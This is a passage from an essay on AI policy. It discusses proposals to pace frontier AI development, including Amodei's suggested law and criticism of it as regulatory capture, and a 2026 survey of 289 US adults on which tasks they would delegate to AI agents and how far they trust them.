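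Market pressure will help determine how long AI companies hold back, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who welcomed the August pause. She described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay.

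Many people in the industry want governments to relieve that pressure. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than Toner's "enough time", but it may end before the safety work is finished.

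David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. That motive is hard to rule out, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But calls for such rules also fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition, because a company that could safely slow down alone would have less need for a law. They fit Jedlička's account too, because people organised against a danger before most of it had arrived.

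Pacing the development of stronger models would do little about the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a travel firm could still hand more decisions to the models it already has.

### What 289 people would hand over

Customers influence that slower process. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks, ranging from finding recipes to interpreting medical symptoms. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, which produced 2,601 ratings.

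In 15% of answers, people wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. The share wanting full automation was 25% for communication and 21% for travel, but only 11% for professional work and 10% for mental health. On a five-point scale, people trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43). The respondents were probably more open to AI than most people, since all had used it and 62% viewed it favourably.

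Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, choice or final approval. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have assumed they would give approval and not mentioned it. What people say they want may also differ from what they do, as with Claude Code users who switch off permission requests.

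People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated than people who had not, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Expecting to save money was also associated with wanting more automation, and trust in the agent had a much stronger association than either prior use or expected savings. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference. The link with prior use would fit people gradually getting used to handing over more, but Wheeler and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so people who like delegating may have tried it first.

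People were willing to pay a median of $3 a month for an automated travel task. That covers less than four minutes of labour at $50 an hour, so a company selling an AI travel agent at that price could hardly afford to have staff check the bookings. The traveller or another program would have to check them.
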